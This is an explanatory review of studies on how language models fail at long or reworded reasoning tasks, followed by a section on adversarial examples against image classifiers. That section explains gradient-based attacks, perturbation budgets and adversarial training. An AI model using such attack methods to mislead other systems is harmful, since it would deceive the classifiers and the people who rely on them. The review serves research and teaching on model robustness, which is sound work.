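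The general formula matched most results from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely on one task. The fit doesn't establish the mechanism, because a version in which the inaccuracies build up more slowly matched the data about as well. The researchers chose between the two partly by which was easier to interpret.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

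A sudden drop of this kind was the main finding of a widely discussed study from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, language models that write a long chain of thought before answering. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust:

- the Tower of Hanoi
- Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks
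- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present

Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles while using fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

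Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the design of the tests had caused the failures. The most damaging objection was that the study had counted failures on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much a model could write. At about 10 tokens a move, a solution for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models almost always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. However, the token limit is enough for 12 disks, and most models failed before reaching nine disks. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much they can write.

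Apple's researchers revised the paper to remove Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that models made illegal moves long before running out of space. With eight disks, the first error typically came at about move 40 of 255. A model that had only stopped early would have written a correct but incomplete list. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a seven-disk puzzle. The model made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one. It listed 40 more moves and wrote that the puzzle was solved, though it had listed only about half the moves a solution requires.

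Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer could not be the obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

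On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. The solution is long but repetitive, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Four or five pairs with a boat for three were much harder, although their solutions are far shorter. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than either side's. Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but token limits don't explain the errors on the Tower of Hanoi. Those errors look like failures to carry out a known procedure, as Sinha and colleagues argue, because the models followed the right plan for dozens of moves before making a mistake, and supplying the method didn't help. A model that writes a correct program can reproduce the method, but it may have learned the program from its training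 data, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

The failures on River Crossing are harder to explain by compounding errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed the puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and produced valid moves only up to about the fourth, but it almost always solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the model may have seen few examples.

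Later models avoid some of these failures. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds on Blocks World, and that its chain of thought grows in proportion to the length of the plan instead of shrinking on harder puzzles. It also did well when the researchers disguised the puzzle, which makes it less likely that it relied on memorised solutions. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, still reports a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes long enough.

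Apple's researchers did not allow tools because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. They compared this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, measured how much difference tools make. The model had to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step it received all the correct earlier terms and a new set of examples. It had to calculate and cancel the known terms' contribution to each example, then identify the next term from what remained.

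The earlier terms were always correct, so a model's past mistakes could not cause new ones. Accuracy on the next term still collapsed as the formula grew longer, though the strongest models stayed accurate on longer formulas than small ones did. When the models could write and run code, accuracy did not collapse, even in small models. The same paper mentions OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as a sign that language models can reason about new problems. A system could produce such a result and still calculate unreliably without code, particularly if it can check its work with a program.

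### Tasks with many interacting parts

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (Fesser and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Harvard University's Kempner Institute and Harvard Medical School, proposes another explanation for some of these failures. A task with few steps may still be hard because a solver must consider many things at once. The paper defines a task's relational complexity as the smallest number of independent items that a solver must keep in mind at once to carry out a step. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 on problems from algebra, biology and chemistry.

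The best evidence that this differs from compounding comes from a chemistry task in which models had to decide whether all the molecules in a set had the same chemical formula. A solver can check the molecules one by one and needs only the shared formula and the current molecule, so the relational complexity is two regardless of the set's size. Compounding errors should make larger sets harder, but average accuracy rose from 56% with five molecules to 71% with 50.

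The algebra results are harder to interpret. The models were given a grid of numbers with one missing and chose from eight answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. When every number was the same or each row went up by a fixed amount, the models scored at least 91%, even on 30 by 30 grids. On 9 by 9 grids where the last number in each row was the sum of the others, sometimes with the sign reversed, GPT-5.2 scored 21% and the other two models did no better than guessing.

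Fesser and colleagues give the sum a relational complexity of nine on such a grid, one for each number in the row. But a solver can add the numbers one at a time and remember only the running total, just as it can check molecules individually. GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. The models may therefore have had more trouble discovering the rule, which nobody had told them, than applying it. On two other algebra tasks, accuracy rose with the size of the grid, perhaps because a larger grid contains more examples of the rule.

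In the biology task, the models received a family tree of species and their genetic sequences. They had to identify every species that shared a pattern that had evolved separately in different branches. Average accuracy fell from 35% when there were four such species to 1% when there were 25. Of the possible causes the researchers compared, including prompt length, the number of species explained the most variation for all three models.

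However, compounding errors could produce the same fall, because an answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right species. If a model gets all four species right 35% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets each species right about 77% of the time. It would then get all 25 right only about 0.1% of the time, an even steeper fall than the one observed.

In the Kempner Institute article *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, John (2026) describes the tasks as relatively simple for people. That is plausible for the number grids but less plausible for finding 25 species among sequences hundreds of letters long.

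Raising the thinking limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens improved accuracy by only 2 to 3% on two algebra tasks and made almost no difference in chemistry. The higher limit is a quarter of what Apple's study allowed, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from much longer chains of thought.

Tools did not help with the hardest chemistry task either. The models were given some of the molecules that share a formula and had to list the rest, 29 on average. They found 26% of them without tools and about 9% with RDKit, a standard chemistry program. RDKit can read and compare molecular structures, but the model still has to devise a way to generate every possible one. In Koplow and colleagues' task, by contrast, a short program could do the whole calculation for the next term.

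## Failures when a simple question is reworded or padded

Long multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi get harder as the number of steps grows. Language models can also fail on questions that take only two or three steps when someone changes the numbers, adds an irrelevant clause or reorders the facts.

### New numbers in old problems

The best-known study of such changes, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), is now of historical interest because its models date from 2024 or earlier. It started with GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems that require only basic arithmetic. The collection is public, so a model may have seen its questions and answers during training. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. This produced 50 tests of 100 questions, all of which required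 the same reasoning as the originals.

Each model's score varied from test to test, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. The average drops ranged from 0.3% to 9.2%, according to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that models match a question to similar ones from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

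The variation between tests is poor evidence for that conclusion, because chance alone would produce about as much. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 50 tests of 100 questions will typically span about 18 points, or somewhat less if some questions are harder than others.

The drop from originals to variants is better evidence, but it could mean either that the models memorised the originals or that the variants are slightly harder, for example because they contain larger numbers. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so a small difference in difficulty would lower nearly all their scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose numbers close to those in GSM8K and reported that the models' arithmetic stayed accurate in that range. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of the study, aims to separate these effects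 by checking whether each model's drop is larger than chance can explain, then how much of the drop larger numbers account for.

### An irrelevant clause

The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

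Clauses like this lowered the accuracy of every model tested. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason* reports a drop of 17.5% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These drops are too large to be due to chance. The researchers also put eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause in the prompt. This helped some weaker models considerably but didn't help some others.

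A model that makes a wrong subtraction may still be able to reason. People who write word problems usually mention a quantity because the solver needs it, so a model may reasonably try to use it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation. Apple had not released the padded questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a supposedly irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 questions. On the 945 usable questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same drop as in the original study.

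GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant and rejected 88% of them. For example, it rejected a clause in a basketball question about a review that changed three of a player's baskets from three points to two. On the remaining 117 questions, the models' accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But the drop also disappeared for the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so the questions must explain the change, rather than progress since then. The models seem to have acted mainly on clauses that could plausibly matter.

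The evidence for this is still limited. A set of 117 questions is too small to rule out a drop of a few points. A language model used as the judge could also bias the result by rejecting the clauses that tend to mislead language models. Ambiguity is a weak explanation for the error about Oliver, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

### The car wash

Unlike the kiwi question, which includes a detail the solver should ignore, the car-wash question leaves out a fact the solver has to supply. Someone who wants their car washed at a car wash 50 metres from home asks whether to drive or walk. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces answers from Google's Gemini and from DeepSeek that recommend walking because the distance is so short. One answer adds that the only reason to drive would be difficulty walking.

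This looks like a shortcut. When people ask whether to walk or drive a very short distance, usually only the traveller needs to get there, so "walk" is good advice. A model that has learned this pattern will answer most such questions correctly even if its answers don't depend on what the trip is for.

A single question can't show how general the problem is, so Wu and colleagues built a test called SaliTrap. Its 1,145 requests depend on something impossible and contain an average of six numbers that could prompt a calculation. In one request, the user asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. In others, the user wants to navigate by compass in a very strong magnetic field, to raise the mark of a past exam by studying for it now, or to pay a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park. The correct response is to point out the impossibility instead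 of carrying out the task. SaliTrap therefore also tests whether a model will refuse a request, which the car-wash question does not.

The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, responded correctly to 54.8% of the requests, and eight models scored below 30%. These rates are not estimates of how often models make such errors in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a model had failed. Four strong models took turns attempting the draft requests, and when one succeeded, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better. All four, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were also among the 12 models tested, so the selection probably lowered their scores more than the others'.

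The models failed in different ways:

| Model | Pointed out the problem and stopped | Noticed early but complied | Noticed late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |

Wu and colleagues define the rate in the last column as the share of answers that never question the task. The published figures add up only if the rate also includes answers that question it late.

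GLM-5.1 noticed the problem early about as often as Opus 4.7 did, but was much more likely to do the impossible calculation anyway. It did so in about 62% of the answers in which it noticed early, compared with 20% for Opus 4.7. The paper's summary figure for GLM-5.1 is 86.2%, but that leaves out every case in which the model recognised the problem and stopped. Some of the answers counted as failures may be less harmful than that label suggests. For example, a model would fail if it warned the user that supermarkets don't accept game tokens and then worked out the bill at length.

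### Asking again without the distraction

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge or had failed to use it. This is a question of elicitation, which means changing the prompt, format, tools or training so that a model shows a capacity it already has. For every case in which one of four models had noticed the problem but complied, they asked again in three ways. The first added a hint that the task might be impossible. The second stated that the request contained an impossible premise and asked the model to identify it. The third dropped the request and asked only whether the impossible thing was possible.

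With the second and third prompts, all four models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. The hint worked nearly as well for three models, but Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 60% of its answers.

This result is less informative than it seems. The models had already identified the problem in all these cases, so they evidently had the knowledge. Every task in the test was also impossible, so a model that called everything impossible would have scored perfectly.

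Wu and colleagues got better evidence about the missed problems by running all 1,145 requests again on two models, with an added instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible. The share of problems missed or noticed late fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models must therefore have already had most of the relevant knowledge.

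Even so, their rates of correct responses rose only to 57.4% and 42.5%, because they still often complied after noticing. Another version required them to first state in one sentence whether the task was possible. They then missed even fewer problems but complied more often, and their rates of correct responses fell to 43.8% and 32.1%. A change in the instructions can improve one part of a model's behaviour and worsen another. These rates also do not show how often the same instructions would make a model object to an ordinary request.

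A few trials of a question like this can easily mislead because the surrounding prompt matters so much. The BGR reporter asked o1-preview the kiwi question and got the right answer. That is consistent with Apple's results, since a model whose average accuracy has dropped by 17.5% will still answer many such questions correctly.

### Is it in the list?

Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked models whether a short list contained a particular item, for example whether the set of hearts, diamonds, clubs and spades contains "North". This task has almost nothing in it to mislead a model, unlike SaliTrap's long and deliberately misleading requests. They used 22 sets of four words or numbers, listed the items in every possible order, and phrased the question in 2,880 ways, some in English and some as Python code. Seven open models gave one-word answers to more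 than 60 million questions in total.

The models were usually right, with accuracy ranging from 94.7% for the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. But the errors depended on details that don't affect the correct answer. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly that a list of hearts, clubs and spades doesn't contain "East", then gave the wrong answer when clubs and spades changed places. Five of the seven models were more likely to answer that a missing item was in the list if it was related to the listed items.

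The order of the items affected a few percent of the questions. This share is considerably larger than the models' error rates because a single bad order is enough for a question to count as affected.

The models also made different mistakes. In one of the English formats, every phrasing led at least one model into an error, and more phrasings worked perfectly for exactly one model than for any larger number of models. In the other formats, a few phrasings produced no errors from any model. Hergert and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust concept of a set. That is a strong claim to base on one-word answers from models that their developers have since replaced, particularly when some phrasings worked every time. The results do show that a phrasing that is reliable for one model may not work for another.

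### Who is in front?

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter way to test whether a model has a skill. They define the skill by a family of problems that all require the same rule at any size. A program generates new problems from the family, works out the right answers, and writes each problem in several equivalent wordings. Their condition for competence is that a model answers correctly in every wording at every size. Because any test is finite, theirs can only show that a model fails this condition.

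They applied the method to people standing in a line. For a line of eight people, the prompt lists their names and gives seven facts, such as "James is in front of Andrew", both in random order. The question is whether one of the two people at the ends is in front of the other. A second version states some of the facts the other way around, for example as "Andrew is behind James", and shuffles the names and facts again. They generated 200 pairs of prompts for each line length, from 4 people to 1,024.

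A solver can answer the question without reconstructing the line. Each person in the middle appears in two facts, but the people at the ends appear in only one. If the question is whether Heather is in front of Michelle, and the only fact about Heather is that she is in front of Charles, then Heather must be first and the answer is yes. Jiang and Zhai point out that longer lines therefore don't necessarily require more steps of reasoning. A longer line does make the relevant fact harder to find, since with 1,024 names it is one of 1,023 facts.

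GPT-4.1, which does not write a chain of thought unless asked, answered both wordings correctly in 97.0% of pairs when the line had four names. With 1,024 names, its accuracy was 77.5% on the original wording and 68.5% on the other, and it answered both correctly in 56.8% of the pairs for which it gave two valid answers. That is close to the roughly 53% expected if its errors on the two wordings were unrelated, so at that length its success on one wording was a poor guide to its success on the other.

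Some of the inconsistency comes from randomness in how models choose their words, so Jiang and Zhai also sent the original prompts twice. Averaged over all lengths, GPT-4.1 changed its answer in 3.6% of cases when the prompt was identical and 12.1% when it was reworded. GPT-5-mini changed its answer in 25% of cases when the prompt was identical and 33% when it was reworded, but its accuracy was nearly the same on both wordings, at 70% and 72%.

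Shuffling the facts changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by at most 1.4 percentage points, but turning all the facts around as well lowered it by a further 9.1 and 11.2 points, respectively. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in the original wording lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered yes to 78% of these left-right questions, although yes was correct for only half. The same change raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.2%, putting it ahead of GPT-4.1.

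### What longer reasoning changes

These models answered with little or no chain of thought. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4, whose users can choose how much effort it puts into reasoning before it answers:

| GPT-5.4's reasoning effort | Original wording, 4 to 1,024 names | Reworded, 4 to 1,024 names | Original wording, 2,048 names | Reworded, 2,048 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
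| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect up to 1,024 names. With 2,048 names, it got 94% right on the original wording but only 65% on the reworded version, where guessing would score 50%. It had not run out of space, and it wrote slightly more reasoning for the reworded prompts than for the originals.

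At low effort and this length, the model gave the same answer to both wordings 82.5% of the time, more often than at high effort. But its accuracy was close to chance, so the matching answers were often wrong.

The fall at 2,048 names may not be due to length, because the rewording also changed. Lines of up to 1,024 people had all their reversed facts in one stretch at the end. With 2,048 people, each fact had an even chance of being reversed, so the two forms were mixed throughout. Mixing alone can make the task harder, since GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning fell from 82.6% to 74.9% when the researchers spread the reversed facts along the shorter lines. A test of length would need to use the same kind of rewording at every length.

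When Qwen3.5-27B reasoned first, it often reached its limit of 24,000 tokens before finishing. The answers it finished were right at least 99.6% of the time. With unfinished answers counted as wrong, it scored 87.0% on the original wording and 79.1% on the other wording. A higher limit might have fixed most of those failures, whereas GPT-5.4's errors at 2,048 names came from completed answers.

Jiang and Zhai caution that the test doesn't distinguish between drawing the wrong conclusion, failing to find the relevant fact and mishandling the wording. Failing on very long lines also doesn't show that a model lacks useful reasoning abilities elsewhere. In a second task, which involved following chains of if-then rules, all eight models tested without extended reasoning scored close to chance once there were 32 rules. In this task too, longer problems differed from shorter ones in more than the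 number of steps needed.

### Training on the ordering task

The researchers also tried to correct the weakness by training Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that did little better than guessing. They first trained it on worked examples that used other relations, such as who arrived earlier. It learned those perfectly, but its accuracy on "in front of" rose only from 55.6% to 56.4%.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model tried answers and training made the successful ones more likely, transferred much better. It raised accuracy to 81.2% on the original wording and 75.1% on the "in front of" wording, which was again absent from the training problems. With 256 or more names, however, the model's answers to the two wordings still agreed less often than expected by chance, given how often it answered yes overall.

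An earlier version of the project's generator accidentally listed the names in the same order as the people stood. A model trained on those prompts scored at least 99% at every length up to 2,048 names, but it had learned to read the answer from the list of names. Once the researchers shuffled the names, its accuracy on the original wording fell to 62%. Comparing different presentations exposed the problem before the researchers knew its cause.

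Jiang and Zhai also examined the internal activations of the untrained Qwen3.5-9B. On lines of up to 32 people, the model answered yes to more than 90% of the front-and-behind questions, but a simple classifier could recover the correct answer from its activations almost perfectly for the original wording and nearly as well for the other. The model seems to have had the information it needed but defaulted to yes.

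That explanation seems insufficient for longer lines. With 256 names, the classifier did only slightly better than guessing on the reworded prompts. The network may still have contained the answer, either in a form the classifier couldn't detect or in a part the researchers didn't examine.

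## Adversarial examples in image recognition

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model errs. With photographs, searching for such an alteration takes little computation and almost always succeeds against a network that nobody has trained to resist it. Jiang and Zhai reversed and shuffled the facts in their questions, but they didn't search for the arrangement that would cause a particular model to make the most errors. The rival that beat KataGo came from a related search, over moves in a game instead of pixels.

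### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a particular wrong label. Their program approximated this change, since finding the exact minimum is too hard. For every network and picture they tried, it found an altered version that looked almost the same to a person but that the network mislabelled. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole series of altered photographs as ostriches. Over 64 pictures, the typical change to a pixel was about 0.65% of the range from black to white.

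Adversarial changes are easy to miss because nearly all small changes are harmless. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, targeted changes of about 6% of the brightness range reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. A tester who only adds random noise will therefore greatly overestimate the network's robustness.

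An adversarial example made for one network often causes errors in another. In one experiment, examples made for a small digit-recognition network caused a larger one to err 6.6% of the time, and examples made for the larger one caused the smaller to err 20.3% of the time. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either. Some examples even transferred between networks trained on entirely different pictures, so the weakness could not be due to one network's random starting weights.

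### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets created by a deep network's complicated response to its input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the cause was much simpler, and that even a plain weighted sum has the same weakness.

Consider a classifier that multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

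score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most e. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. Every input then pushes the score upwards, and the total shift is:

shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so n is 150,528. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier converts scores into probabilities in the standard way, that is enough to raise a label's probability from 5% to 95%.

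Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the score typically moves by only about 0.015, which is 388 times less than the attacker's shift of 5.9. This ratio is the square root of n, the number of inputs, so the attacker's advantage over chance grows with the number of pixels. The 5.9 depends on the assumed weights, which tend to be smaller in models with more inputs. But even if the weights shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of n, the attacker's shift still grows with the size of the picture.

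Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel's brightness changed by a quarter of the full range. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits. Engineers build deep networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, although the networks aren't linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that deep networks therefore have the same weakness, and that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights.

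A later test contradicts part of the linear explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions within which the output is exactly linear. If the explanation were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different ones, and that the network is significantly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The argument about many small changes may still be roughly right, since the slope could stay similar from one region to the next. It explains why high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable, but not which patterns the attack exploits.

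### Attacking and training with gradients

The linear argument led to a quick attack. Back-propagation can find how a small change in each pixel would alter the loss, as it does for the weights in training. The attacker moves every pixel by the full allowance e in whichever direction increases the loss. This takes one step, whereas the search by Szegedy and colleagues took many.

Mądry and colleagues used a stronger version. It starts from a random point within the allowed range and takes several small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss, recalculating the direction every time. If a step takes a pixel outside the allowed range, the attack moves that pixel back to the limit. A common setting for small photographs takes ten steps of 2/255 and allows each value to change by up to 8/255 in total.

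This procedure isn't guaranteed to find the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several pictures, and it ended at many different altered versions with very similar losses. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, though they couldn't exclude a few isolated changes that were far more damaging.

Adversarial training uses the attack to improve the network. It is a min-max problem, in which the attacker chooses the changes that maximise the loss and the trainer looks for the weights that minimise the average of this maximum loss. For each batch of pictures, the training program attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. It attacks the updated network afresh for the next batch, so learning to recognise a fixed set of altered pictures is not enough.

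Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training using their one-step attack. The attack made a digit-recognition network err 89.4% of the time before this training and 17.9% after it. Training on random noise instead left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected if random changes cancel out. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%.

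With the stronger attack, Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on attacked digits and 46% on attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They needed much larger networks than ordinary classification requires, because a network that must classify every allowed version of a picture correctly has to learn a more complicated boundary between classes.

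The method is also slow, because the program must run the network repeatedly to construct each attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) likewise identifies these repeated attacks as the reason the method is hard to apply to larger networks and image collections.

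### Progress and the cost in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. In April 2026, its main list for CIFAR-10, which allows each value to change by 8/255, included these results:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and others | 87.14% | 44.04% |
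| Leading model, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading model comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. None of the defended models on the list appears to be newer than 2024, so the lack of recent progress may partly reflect a loss of interest in the benchmark. With 100 classes instead of ten, the top-ranked model correctly classifies 75.22% of ordinary pictures and only 42.66% of attacked ones.

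The figures for accuracy under attack are upper limits, and other attacks have lowered several of them. A variant of the leading model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10% and moved it out of first place. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020, near the bottom of the list, keep less than 2% of their accuracy in the standard test. The 2017 result has fallen only from 46% to 44%.

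Some methods avoid the problem by proving that no allowed change can alter the network's answer for a given picture. One network of this kind on the list has a proven accuracy of 32.24%, close to the 32.64% it scores under attack. But its accuracy on ordinary pictures is 44.73%, about half that of a typical defended network without a proof.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, by more than the table shows. The leading robust model scores about one percentage point below the undefended network, but that network is fairly small and was trained without the extra pictures. The best undefended classifiers score 99.5% on CIFAR-10, and the leading robust model makes about 13 times as many errors on ordinary pictures as they do.

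*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On ordinary pictures, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on the main CIFAR-10 list, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published score for an undefended network of exactly the same design and used a similar one instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. The loss of accuracy is considerable either way, and an engineer who expects few attacks may reasonably choose an undefended network.

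### What more computing power could achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far adversarial training could go with larger networks and more data. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures, which an image generator had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted the resulting losses to a formula which, for a perfect image generator, reads:

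loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are positive constants, so the first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow. The last term, E, is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited. According to the fit, this loss corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues used these formulas to design their own leading model. The formulas showed that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data. One of the new networks beat the previous record by about one percentage point with the same amount of computation and less than a third of the weights. But approaching 90% accuracy by scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the leading model used. They estimate that this would take 25,000 of the fastest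 chips of the time about 3,000 years.

Such a long extrapolation is fragile, and it applies only to one method and one family of networks. The researchers point out that a better training method could change the estimate. The fit does show that moderate increases in scale won't solve the problem on a dataset of tiny images that undefended networks classify almost perfectly. Carefully constructed text can also mislead language models, and some researchers have concluded from results like this one that making such large models robust may be impractical.

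To find out why accuracy was predicted to level off at 90% rather than approach 100%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that their model had got wrong. They often made mistakes too. Assuming they would have classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%.

The team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become too vague to recognise. Another group, 39% of the invalid pictures, clearly showed an object of a different class, and for these most of the human judges named the same class as the network. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

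About 10 of the 26 percentage points the model loses on the benchmark may therefore come from pictures that people also misread, while the other 16 or so still separate it from human performance. This estimate relies on only three judges, who knew the purpose of the study, and is probably too favourable to people, since they would surely have misread some of the other pictures. Even so, it undermines the benchmark's assumption that limiting the change to each value to 8/255 keeps every picture recognisable.

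### Training on labels that look wrong

Research on defences treats adversarial examples as a flaw to remove. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the attacks exploit patterns that help classify images, although people can't see them.

They define a feature as any number that can be computed from a picture, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature f so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, that is, if

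E[ y × f(x) ] > 0

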